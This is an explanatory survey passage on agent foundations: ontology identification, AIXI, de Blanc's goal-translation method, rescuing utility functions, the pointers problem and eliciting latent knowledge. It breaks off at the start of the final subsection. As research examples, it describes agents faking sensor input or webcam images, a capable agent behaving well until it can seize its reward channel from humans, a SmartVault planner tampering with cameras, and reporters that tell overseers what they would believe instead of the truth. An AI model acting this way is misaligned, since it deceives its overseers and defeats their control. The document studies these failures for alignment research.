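# Specifying an agent's values through concepts in the physical world

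## Goals for an agent that is part of the world it acts on

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that uses mathematics to study how an ideal reasoner and decision-maker would work. An agent here is any system that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most of the goals people have in mind for an agent refer to things outside it, such as the health of a patient or the number of whales in the sea. These are external concepts, meaning kinds of things in the world that a goal refers to and that the agent's observations do not define. It is hard to state a goal about an external concept when the agent must learn from its observations what the world consists of, and harder still when the agent is a physical part of that world.

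The standard example is the goal of making diamond. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a program that, run on an enormous but finite computer, would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons. The score for a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded in this way, measured according to relativity.

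The goal is deliberately simple. Diamond has a crisp definition and the imagined computer has all the power it needs, so any remaining difficulty must come from something other than the complexity of human values or a lack of computing power. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented under the page that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the real one. If he is right, the complexity of human values accounts for less of the difficulty of giving them to a machine than it seems to.

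### AIXI, an agent outside its world

The usual mathematical model of an ideal agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a Cartesian agent, meaning the model treats it as separate from its environment and links the two only by observations and actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of what such models leave out, compares AIXI to a person named Alexei playing a video game. Alexei presses buttons and sees pixels, but nothing in the game can touch his brain.

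AIXI builds on a method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. As Soares (2015) describes the method in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, an environment is a computer program that writes bits one at a time. The predictor starts with every possible program and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. After each new bit, it discards every program that would have written a different bit. The probability it assigns to the next bit being a 1 is the share of the remaining weight held by programs that write a 1 next. Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the bits.

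Hutter added actions and rewards. At each step *k* the agent sends out an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and the environment returns an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* together with a number *r<sub>k</sub>*, the reward. With a planning horizon of *m* steps, AIXI chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

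The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer, *q* is a program for it, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of that program. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would output this sequence of observations and rewards in response to the actions *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a<sub>m</sub>*, so programs that conflict with the history so far are excluded. The square bracket adds up the rewards still to come. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment may return and pick the best action at each later step.

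AIXI needs no extra rule to make it explore. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that an action that reduces uncertainty already has a high expected reward, because it helps the agent get more reward later. The paper describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting of environments, though some may do better in particular environments. Nobody can run AIXI, because it is not computable. Hutter's retrospective, *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), presents it as a theory or formal definition more than an algorithm.

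### Pictures of diamonds

AIXI maximises *r*, a number that arrives on its input channel, and nothing in its formula refers to diamond. A designer could connect *r* to a webcam, so that reward is high whenever the picture shows diamonds. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on Arbital, a former website for explanatory articles on alignment, points out that AIXI could then do well by building a device that takes over the webcam and feeds it pictures of diamonds. Soares gives a similar example, in which an agent rewarded when its video stream shows smiling faces will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and make sure it stays there.

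Real diamonds would also produce the reward, but the agent makes them only if that is the easiest way to get the right picture. Better sensors make faking harder but don't remove the incentive. Soares argues that having humans hand out the reward doesn't help much either. They can penalise the tampering they notice, so a capable agent would behave well until it could permanently take the reward channel from them. That is a prediction about an idealised maximiser, but Soares also cites a small real case. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit, and the search produced a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

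One could replace the reward with some other function. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) generalises AIXI to a wider class of utility functions, which give a value to each possible history of interaction. But a history contains only actions and observations, so two identical histories get the same value even if the agent was observing a heap of diamonds in one and a photograph of diamonds in the other.

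The obvious remedy, defining the goal over states of the world, is unavailable in AIXI because its hypotheses don't represent such states in any fixed form. Each hypothesis is a program whose output has a known meaning, such as the bits the webcam will send, but whose inner workings can be anything. One successful program might track every atom in the room. Arbital describes another that simulates a large universe, finds an advanced civilisation in it, and gives that civilisation a motive to predict AIXI's next observation. To count the real diamonds according to this program, a utility function would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and even this would work only if those thoughts included an estimate of the diamonds in the outer world.

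So the designer has to specify in advance what the states are. Arbital describes an agent of this kind, called AIXI-atomic. Its hypotheses are all simulations of classical atoms, as physicists conceived of them before they knew about nuclei. The simulation represents each carbon atom as the code 6 followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to, and the utility function counts the 6s whose list contains exactly four other 6s. A fixed rule converts simulated light falling on the webcam into predicted webcam data. If the world did consist of classical atoms, a photograph of a diamond would add nothing to this agent's utility, as the designer intended.

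Our world does not consist of classical atoms. To explain the results of quantum experiments, AIXI-atomic would need a hypothesis in which a world of classical atoms produces them. The simplest candidate is a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls the webcam. The agent would come to believe in that computer and try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside it. It would place no value on diamonds made of protons, neutrons and electrons, because none of its available hypotheses contains them. Arbital does not predict what behaviour would follow.

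An ontology is the set of basic objects and states that a model uses to describe the world. AIXI-atomic's ontology consists of atoms and bonds, while that of a later physics consists of quantum fields. An agent is in an ontological crisis, the subject of the next section, when its goal is stated in an ontology it has replaced. AIXI-atomic cannot have such a crisis because it has no way to adopt a new ontology. Ontology identification is the general problem of making a goal refer to the same things in the world however the agent comes to represent them. Starting from today's physics would not remove this problem, because physicists have worked with quantum fields for less than a century and something else may underlie them.

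### Agents inside the world

Any agent that people could build would run on a physical computer. A naturalised agent, or embedded agent, is modelled as a physical part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Garrabrant's example is Emmy, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. Their survey lists several ways in which her position differs from Alexei's.

No clear boundary separates Emmy's inputs and outputs from the rest of the world. A large enough world may also contain other copies of her, making it unclear which copy her decision controls. The lack of a clear boundary affects her goals as well as her decisions, because a reward "read from the input channel" has a definite meaning only if that channel is well defined.

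She is also smaller than her world, so she cannot hold an exact model of even one world she might be in. Soares shows that limiting AIXI's computation does not help. A predictor that considers only programs that take at most *t* steps of computation per turn needs more than *t* steps per turn to consider them all. Any world that contains the predictor also needs more than *t* steps per turn, so the predictor assigns probability zero to its own existence.

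An agent that is part of the world is made of the same material as everything else, so the world can damage or alter it, and its own thinking has physical effects. Soares illustrates the last point with a game. A box holds ten prizes. The agent may take one, or it may crack the box open and take all ten, but cracking it requires a very long calculation. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. In AIXI's framework, the environment responds only to the agent's actions, so no environment in its set can represent a payoff that depends on how hard the agent thought.

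Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, made an early formal attempt at an agent like Emmy. They removed the channels altogether. The agent at time *t* is a block of bits π<sub>*t*</sub> in the environment's memory, and the environment ρ does all the computing, including the agent's. The value of a history of such blocks is

$$V(\pi_{<t}) := \sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

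where *u* scores the history up to that moment and γ<sub>*t*</sub> says how much time *t* counts. The best agent is the starting program, up to some maximum length, with the highest value. Orseau and Ring give examples in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. The utility might be 1 for as long as a certain pattern, the agent's "heart", survives, or it might be the number of live cells in the entire grid. They note that once the agent starts to interact with its surroundings, the line between them may blur or disappear.

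Counting live cells is a goal over world states, and it works here because we know in advance that the world is a grid of cells. The assumption that we know what the world is made of failed for AIXI-atomic. Soares objects that the definition requires a distribution ρ that already expresses our beliefs about the environment, so it explains little about how an agent inside the world should form such beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant add that a designer who thinks about reality from outside it chooses the agent.

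Recent work has mostly stayed closer to AIXI. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) studied the most direct repair, "joint AIXI", which uses one universal distribution to predict its own actions along with its observations and rewards. They proved that for some sequences of actions it never learns a simple environment in which each reward repeats the last action. This failure depends on an adversary choosing the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself. Rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities add up to one lets it learn every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective AIXI, an older variant in which agent and environment can both consult an oracle that answers questions about machines like themselves and randomises where a definite answer would be contradictory.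 Reflective AIXI still requires unlimited computing power.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of oracle for agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. The true universe is then among the hypotheses, and several such agents can predict one another consistently. An agent of this type has reason to cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, because it expects the copy to do the same. These results improve the account of how an embedded agent predicts and chooses, but the agents in both papers still maximise reward, so a picture of a diamond would satisfy them as well as it satisfies AIXI.

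### What a proposal has to supply

An agent smaller than its world will often know some regularity in it but have no basis for guessing the rest. Knightian uncertainty represents this state as a set of probability distributions, with no weights among them. The classic example, which the *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) traces to John Maynard Keynes and Daniel Ellsberg, compares an urn whose mix of balls you know with one whose mix you don't. For the second urn, the set includes every possible mix. The *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* applies the idea to learning. A hypothesis may state that every other bit is a 0 and leave the remaining bits unspecified, so the agent can use what it has learned without a complete model.

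Even if the agent learns some physics, the laws do not single out any observer, so it also needs a bridge rule, which translates between a description of the physical world and the agent's observations and actions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) gives the example of a rule that turns a quantum wavefunction into a camera's pixel values. AIXI-atomic had its bridge rule built in, but AIXI has to learn one as part of each hypothesis, which has a drawback that a later section discusses.

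The goal usually takes the form of a loss function, which assigns a number to each outcome, where lower is better. For the diamond maximiser, the loss could be minus the number of carbon atoms bonded to four others. Any proposal must define the set of outcomes. Observations are a poor choice because they are too easy to fake, and physical states are hard to use because nobody knows the final list of them. The proposal must also specify how the agent connects the set to what it learns about the world, including physics that its designers never thought of.

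## Translating a goal when the model of the world changes

A designer can supply both things by writing the goal in a model of the world that people understand and adding a rule that translates the goal whenever the agent adopts a better model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) was an early attempt to find such a rule. Its motivating example is an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The movement of atoms determines the temperature in classical physics, but atoms are not clearly defined objects in a quantum model, and the agent's new ontology may not include them. The old utility function is then not defined for any state the agent now believes in, and the agent cannot plan until it has a utility function that covers those states.

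De Blanc wanted the translation to happen before anyone turns the agent on. The programmers would write a utility function for one concrete ontology, and a program would translate it into every other ontology the agent might come to believe. The paper simplifies this to two ontologies, an old one, *O*<sub>0</sub>, and a new one, *O*<sub>1</sub>.

### Matching two models by how they behave

Both ontologies are finite-state models, each with a fixed number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends out a motor symbol, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the symbol and the previous state. The agent then receives a sensor symbol, with probabilities that depend only on the new state. The matrix *T*<sup>*x*</sup> holds the transition probabilities for motor symbol *x*, and the matrix *A* holds the probabilities of the sensor symbols. In each matrix, every column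 corresponds to one state and sums to 1. The two models can have different numbers of states, but they share the same motor and sensor symbols.

The translation is a function φ from the new states to the old ones. It has to run in this direction because the old utility function *U* can only be applied to old states. To value a new state *s*, the agent finds the old states it corresponds to and averages their utilities:

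$$U'(s)=\sum_i \phi_{is}\,U(i)$$

Here φ<sub>*is*</sub> is the probability that the new state *s* corresponds to the old state *i*. This makes φ an axiological map, a function from the physical states of a hypothesis to the states in which value is defined. A later section covers the problems with such maps.

De Blanc reasoned that two models of the same reality should resemble each other, so φ should be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a one-to-one match that preserves all the probabilities. φ should also depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states. To measure the match, De Blanc adds a second function that maps the old states to the new ones. It is written φ<sup>−1</sup>, although it need not be a true inverse. With both functions, either model can be used to simulate the other. To predict what action *x* does to a new state, one converts the state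 with φ, applies the old model's matrix for *x*, and converts the result back with φ<sup>−1</sup>. This prediction should agree with the new model's.

The measure of disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a true distribution *p* and an approximation *q*, it is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* log(*p<sub>i</sub>*/*q<sub>i</sub>*), which is zero when the two are equal and infinite when *q* rules out something that *p* allows. Writing *D* for the total over all columns of a matrix, the method chooses φ and φ<sup>−1</sup> to minimise

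$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The first half measures how well the old model reproduces the new model's transitions and sensor readings, and the second half measures the reverse. The published formula has an extra factor in each sensor term that makes the matrix sizes incompatible, so the version here follows de Blanc's prose description.

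De Blanc tested the method on a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers a fifth square. De Blanc ran a hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values and found several local optima. In the best one, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one. The second and fourth squares correspond to the old second and third, and the middle square corresponds to those same two with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

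The corridor is an easy test because the sensor already identifies the right end. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old second square, the same map would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. Those utilities are a reasonable guess, but no fact about the corridor makes them correct. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is much less true of the new corridor's middle square, where the round trip returns to the same square with probability only 0.276 and lands on each neighbour with probability about 0.36.

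The method cannot yet handle the temperature example. De Blanc calls it ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. The paper leaves open how to treat continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change.

### A worked case with two isotopes

A smaller example can be solved by hand. Suppose the old model describes a tray that is either empty, with a utility of 0, or holds a diamond, with a utility of 1. The agent can wait, which changes nothing, or make a fresh diamond, which replaces whatever was on the tray. A camera shows whether the tray is empty. The agent then learns that carbon comes in isotopes. Its new model has three states, namely an empty tray, a carbon-12 diamond and a carbon-14 diamond. The two diamonds look the same to the camera and, to keep the numbers simple, the agent makes each kind half of the time.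 The best maps are

$$\phi=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \phi^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&\tfrac12\\0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

The camera readings match exactly, and so do the predictions about making a diamond. The only error is in the predictions about waiting. In the new model a carbon-12 diamond stays a carbon-12 diamond, but the old model doesn't distinguish isotopes, so its imitation of the new model gives that outcome a probability of one half. This adds an error of log<sub>2</sub> 2, or one bit. The carbon-14 diamond adds another bit, and no other pair of maps has a total error below two bits. The translated utilities are 0, 1 and 1.

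A designer who never cared about isotopes would be happy with this. Another might have wanted to exclude carbon-14, perhaps because it is radioactive, and so would have preferred 0, 1 and 0. But both wrote the same utility function before they knew about isotopes, and both have the same matrices, so the method has to give them the same translation.

The example also works in reverse, when two concepts merge. Suppose the agent starts with the three-state model, values only carbon-12 diamonds, and then learns that the two kinds of diamond were never distinct. The maps swap roles, and the single kind of diamond gets a utility of one half. The method treats the nonexistent distinction as if it were a fact the agent is unsure about.

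The method can mistranslate a goal even when the two models match exactly. Suppose both models have the same three states and are identical, and the agent values only carbon-12. Exchanging the two isotopes leaves every matrix unchanged, so a map that exchanges them has a total error of zero, just like the correct map. The agent can't use the labels to break the tie, because de Blanc requires that names be irrelevant. The same problem would arise for a goal of helping one of two people whom the model describes identically. The method also can't rate a newly discovered state above the best state in the old model or below the worst, because every translated utility is an average of old ones.

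### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital divides the ontology identification problem into two parts. In the first, the unknown substrate, the designer doesn't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. In the second, the unknown representation, the designer might know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to find them in the agent's model. De Blanc's method is relevant to both parts because it needs no labels on the new states, but it does need a model whose states and probabilities someone can list.

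An AI might learn atomic physics from its programmers and discover nuclear physics later. With common sense, it would conclude that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and that it should keep counting the same diamonds. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and states that nobody had even a candidate formula for it. This claim either overlooks de Blanc's formula or excludes it because it applies only to small finite models.

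AIXI-atomic, which could only believe in worlds of classical atoms, shows what happens without rebinding. Arbital points out that it behaves just as it would if it believed in universes made of quarks (the particles inside protons) but gave all those universes the same utility.

An agent would probably need to translate its goal even before it discovered new physics. A realistic agent would use a multi-level map of the world, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. It might find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about what they are made of, and its goal would need translating then. According to Arbital, there was no known formal theory of probability for maps with several levels.

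The agent could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure how to translate its goal. But if its definition of a programmer also mentions carbon atoms, it must first work out how to identify the programmers in a model based on quantum fields.

A commenter on the Arbital page objected that the problem arises only because the goal is written directly into a hard-coded ontology. The commenter argued that an agent that had learned from its perceptions what a programmer is could apply the same learning under a new physics, adjusting its beliefs about programmers and physics together. This is a good reason not to hand-code the goal, but it does not settle cases like carbon-14, where everything the agent learned from fits more than one way of extending the concept. The commenter accepted that getting agents to care about the outside world is a real problem.

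### Rescuing the utility function

People have changed their ontology many times without losing all their values. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a principle for deliberately preserving values through such changes. When something people value turns out to consist of parts, they should by default value the parts, suitably arranged, as much as they valued the whole.

The article imagines a species that values warmth in the outside world for its own sake. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered kinetic energy of particles. Picturing moving particles doesn't make anyone feel warm, so some members of the species conclude that heat was an illusion and the universe is a cold place. To rescue the utility function, they should look for what the old concept referred to. Heat melts ice and flows from hot objects to cooler ones, and the motion of particles explains both.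 The disordered kinetic energy of the particles in warm water is therefore the heat that the species valued, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

Arbital presents this as a claim about what one should value, not as a discovery. The absence of fundamental heat from the universe doesn't imply that only fundamental heat is worth having. An agent that stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one that valued kinetic energy, so consistency is no reason to prefer one over the other. The argument is meant for people who are still confused about what they value, and it relies on their sense that it would be strange to end up valuing nothing. A related test is to ask what they would have grown up valuing if they had always known the facts and nobody had told them to be upset.

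The closest match in a new model of the world can be the wrong target for a rescued value. Scientists once believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and someone might have decided that this fluid was what made warmth good. After the kinetic theory, the thing most like caloric might be electricity, but valuing electricity would not preserve what that person cared about very well. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling about warmth that came before the false theory and attaching it to kinetic energy. A person who based morality on God's commands and then stopped believing in God could do something similar.

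How far back to go is less clear when no factual mistake was involved. Arbital's example is Alice, who believes in private property and then learns that her body constantly exchanges atoms with the public air. She could extend her theory to cover atoms, or she could start again from her feelings about ownership and reward, and the article leaves the choice open. In either case the rescue depends on how she came to hold the value, which is information that De Blanc's matrices do not contain.

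### Concepts that split or vanish

The warmth-loving species would face a harder question if it had also valued the "heat" of chilli peppers. By default it would keep valuing both kinds of heat, but people might reasonably change their minds on learning how different the two are. Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have some of a person's brain structures and abilities but not others. Redefining "person" in terms of such parts determines how much chimpanzees matter, whether or not anyone intended it to.

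In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that several problems of very different difficulty have been treated as one. Many of them involve differences in granularity, where models describe the same thing at different levels of detail. The easiest have a bridge law, which links a term in one theory to a term in another, as the molecular theory of heat does. A bridge law differs from a bridge rule, which links physics to an agent's observations.

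Other cases have no single link. Many physical states can produce the same pain in different people, or in a human and a chimpanzee, and a goal about pain has to cover all of them. Studying behaviour gives some clues but can mislead. Pärnpuu thinks the hardest cases are those the philosopher Paul Feyerabend called incommensurable, where a new theory replaces the old concepts instead of refining them. Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict the motion of the planets well, but "mass" means different things in each, and Feyerabend held that no logical relation connects their concepts.

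Context can change while the level of detail stays the same. Pärnpuu alters de Blanc's example by putting the agent in the second row of a grid with four squares in each row. The agent can still move only left and right. If the top row turns out to have a fifth square, it is unclear whether the last square in the agent's own row still counts as the "right end". More practically, an agent might drive people to work because this helps the economy. If it learns astronomy and starts measuring its effects against the whole universe, one car journey counts for almost nothing. But a language program that has only considered letters should take punctuation into account after discovering it.

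Pärnpuu suggests that the agent simulate its behaviour under both models and keep the model under which it better achieves the original goal. This works for the language program, whose success is measured by how similar its text is to human writing. But it only works if the measure of success keeps its meaning when the model changes, which is in doubt during an ontological crisis.

Some concepts turn out to refer to nothing. In AXRP's 2022 podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong, an alignment researcher, calls the breakdown of the concepts on which a goal was built "model splintering". His example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. Pärnpuu imagines a medieval designer who builds a machine to fight disease by killing witches. Pärnpuu finds it hard to see what could justify translating a belief about witches into one about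 bacteria.

De Blanc's method would make that translation easily. Suppose that in the old model, people in a village fall ill while a witch is present, and a quarantine drives the witch away. The new model is the same, except that germs take the place of the witch. The two models match perfectly, so φ maps germs to the witch. An agent that wanted to get rid of witches would now want to get rid of germs, which looks like a success, but an agent that wanted to protect witches would now protect germs. Because each column of φ must add up to one, every new state corresponds to some mixture of old states, and the method cannot return the answer that witches do not exist.

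LessWrong's wiki page *Ontological crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear human example of such a crisis. Wei Dai, in *Ontological crisis in humans* (2012), considers it a mild one at most, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and inert matter is much like the same world without the gods. A world of particles is far less familiar. Dai's comparison is with a robot that collects spare change and whose model contains household objects, until a prankster replaces the model with particle physics. The robot's utility function then receives a list of particles instead of coins, and the robot crashes.

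Dai argues that people avoid the crash by never completing the upgrade. They keep a model in which pain is a property attached to a person and one object has the label "self", and they use physics formulas only where these improve a prediction. This spares them from deciding which patterns of particles are pain. Dai doubts that it could continue if people come to have huge numbers of copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. A commenter replied that human values already apply to the physical world, because the brain has one process that turns the world into a mental model and another that judges the model, and one can run the first and then the second. The combined process may well give a clear judgment about an ordinary person in pain, but it is much less clear what it would return for a group mind, which no brain has ever had to model.

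### Choosing between translations

Dai suggests that there may be no principled translation of human values into physics, since evolution put our everyday models together without any plan. Another commenter thought the problem was instead that too many translations are possible. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) gives an example that seems to support the second view. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI that cares only about people who exist now. By the time the programmer dies, people have settled other galaxies, and the AI learns relativity, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about what is happening "now" in distant places.

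The AI could stay closest to the old goal by using the time coordinate of its own frame of reference. Two copies of the AI would then disagree about who counts without disagreeing about any fact. Under special relativity, copies moving at one kilometre per second relative to each other would disagree by about 330 years on what time it is now in a galaxy 100 million light years away. Distant people could gain and lose moral importance repeatedly as the Earth turned. The AI could instead choose a standard frame of reference, or count people only if light from their birth could already have reached it. It could also ask what the programmer hoped to achieve by excluding people who don't exist now, and look for another way to achieve it. The post describes all of these options as somewhat counter-intuitive but does not claim to show that any of them is wrong.

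A best-fitting map would choose the first option, because it selects the criterion most similar to the programmer's. A good fit is evidence that two concepts play the same role in predicting the world. If the old concept had value because of that role, as warmth did for the imagined species, the fit is a good reason to carry the value over. But the fit isn't evidence about why the programmer cared about people who exist now, and the choice between the options depends on that reason.

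*Reward splintering for AI design* proposes guiding such choices with meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to extend one's values, for example simply or consistently. Where these leave several extensions open, the AI would follow a conservative mix of them all. That reduces the harm from picking the wrong one, but somebody still has to choose the meta-preferences and decide what counts as conservative. Mistakes at this stage could be hard to notice. In a typology by Armstrong that Pärnpuu reproduces, an agent whose utility function becomes completely scrambled is less dangerous than one whose utility function becomes very noisy, because people may be able to detect the scrambling.

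## Finding a concept inside a learned model of the world

De Blanc's method needs a list of the states in both models, and nobody has such a list for a model that a machine has learned. A designer could instead let the agent learn whatever model predicts best, look for the part that represents diamonds or people, and attach the goal to that part. The designer would not have to foresee the physics but would need a way to recognise the right part.

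### Describing the goal before the model exists

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed an early version of this approach. Orseau and Ring had recently described a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own observations, and argued that a reward-maximising agent would use it. Hibbard pointed out that people often care about things they can't currently observe. For example, Hibbard's dogs were out of sight, but Hibbard believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy, and did not want a delusion that would make this belief less accurate.

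Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first finds the program *q* that best explains its history *h* of actions and observations, taking into account both how well the program fits and how short it is. It then averages the utility over the sequences of internal states *z* that the program may have gone through:

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

AIXI's hypotheses can take any internal form, but Hibbard's models consist of separate variables connected by rules, which a designer can search. The designer can't write *u<sub>q</sub>* in advance because *q* is still unknown, so they write a description of what the goal refers to. The description of a person might include a name, an address and some photographs. Once the agent has learned its model, a matching algorithm looks for the part that fits the description.

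In Hibbard's worked example, the world has three on/off variables that usually cycle through seven configurations. At each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the opposite of its expected value. The agent sees two of the variables, and it has a delusion box that can overwrite what it sees. Its utility is 1 whenever its guess equals "the environment variable that is not observed". Two on/off variables have only four configurations, so the agent's model needs a third variable to explain a cycle of seven, and that third variable is the one that fits the quoted description. Turning on the box would make the agent's guesses about the hidden variable worse, because they depend on what it sees. Hibbard proved that an agent with this model leaves the box off.

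The proof relies on the 1% chance, because in a world without randomness the agent would no longer need its observations once it had learned the model. The description also fails if the model contains no unobserved variable or more than one. Hibbard's agent then either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists, which is reasonable for "the variable that is not observed". For his more realistic goal, "John Smith is healthy", finding the match is most of the problem.

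### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that this kind of matching is the main conceptual barrier to alignment. He says that most of what people value consists of latent variables, which are quantities that a model infers instead of observing directly. Trees, cars and other people's happiness are all latent variables in our models of the world, because our senses receive only light, sound and the like.

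People care about the actual values of these variables, not only their own estimates. Someone might hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, even if they never find out. An AI that aimed to make people's estimates favorable could do great harm. Suppose it asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures. People rank a world low if its pictures include mass graves, but such pictures mostly come from news reports, so the AI may learn to prefer worlds in which mass killings go unreported.

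Watching what people do wouldn't solve this, because we can't learn from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices can't affect. Asking people to rank the AI's actions wouldn't be enough either, since they may be unable to predict the results. Some actions may not even fit into their model of the world, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit into a premodern person's model.

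The AI should aim for the true values of the latent variables, but a variable has a true value only if something in the world corresponds to it. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that plans with this person's model will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the person's utility function may lack some of its inputs. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, and what "correspond" means.

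A language model can learn from human writing what a diamond is, but that does not by itself solve the problem, because an agent can understand a word without having a goal that refers to the same thing. For example, an agent trained to convince people that it had made diamonds could use its knowledge of exactly what they meant by "diamond" to make better fakes.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turned part of the pointers problem into the question of how to train an AI to report what its own model contains, including facts that people can't check. This problem is usually called ELK.

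The standard example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. A predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the cameras will record. A planner looks for actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would interfere with the cameras so that the video still showed a diamond after a thief had taken it. The predictor may have to represent this interference internally to predict the video correctly, but people watching the video would see nothing wrong.

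The proposed remedy is a reporter, an additional program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on cases they can judge. Two different kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that tracks the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers agree whenever that person would be right. If the diamond is gone but a convincing fake video shows it in place, the simulator answers that it is safe, while the translator answers that it is gone.

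ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and considers it closely related to ontology identification. Preferring the simpler reporter doesn't reliably favor a direct translator, which may have to interpret a very large and unfamiliar model, while a human simulator only has to imitate a person. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, for example by being more sensitive to the predictor's state. A human simulator could also earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after watching the video.

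Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem a formal definition. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. Writing *M<sup>A</sup>* for that model and *o* for what the agent observes, the answer *y* to a question about the variable *Y* is honest if

$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y=y\mid o)\;\ge\;\Pr_{M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible answer }\hat y$$

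Under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest. This suggests training for honesty by rewarding true answers, but the people who give the rewards can make mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that if they make mistakes during training that an agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will reproduce them, because doing so earns the most reward.

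The paper's main theorem covers graders who make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. For example, an agent might learn to judge computer code from an engineer's correct labels. It could learn to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ only when code has faults too subtle for the engineer to find. A training method that does not distinguish between equally capable agents may produce either kind of agent.

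The theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that success can't be guaranteed, but gives no estimate of how often training would fail. It also applies only to methods that judge an agent by its behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, for feedback. However, they assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so training can produce a human simulator even when the agent's model contains exactly the variable people are asking about.

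### Extending the labelled cases

In *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a response to ARC's report, Alex Flint and co-authors ask what would follow if somebody solved the problem. They start with a yes-or-no question that has a definite answer in every case under consideration. People can answer it perfectly in an easy set of cases, and can tell which cases are in that set. For the SmartVault, the easy set might be plans that use only one piece of machinery.

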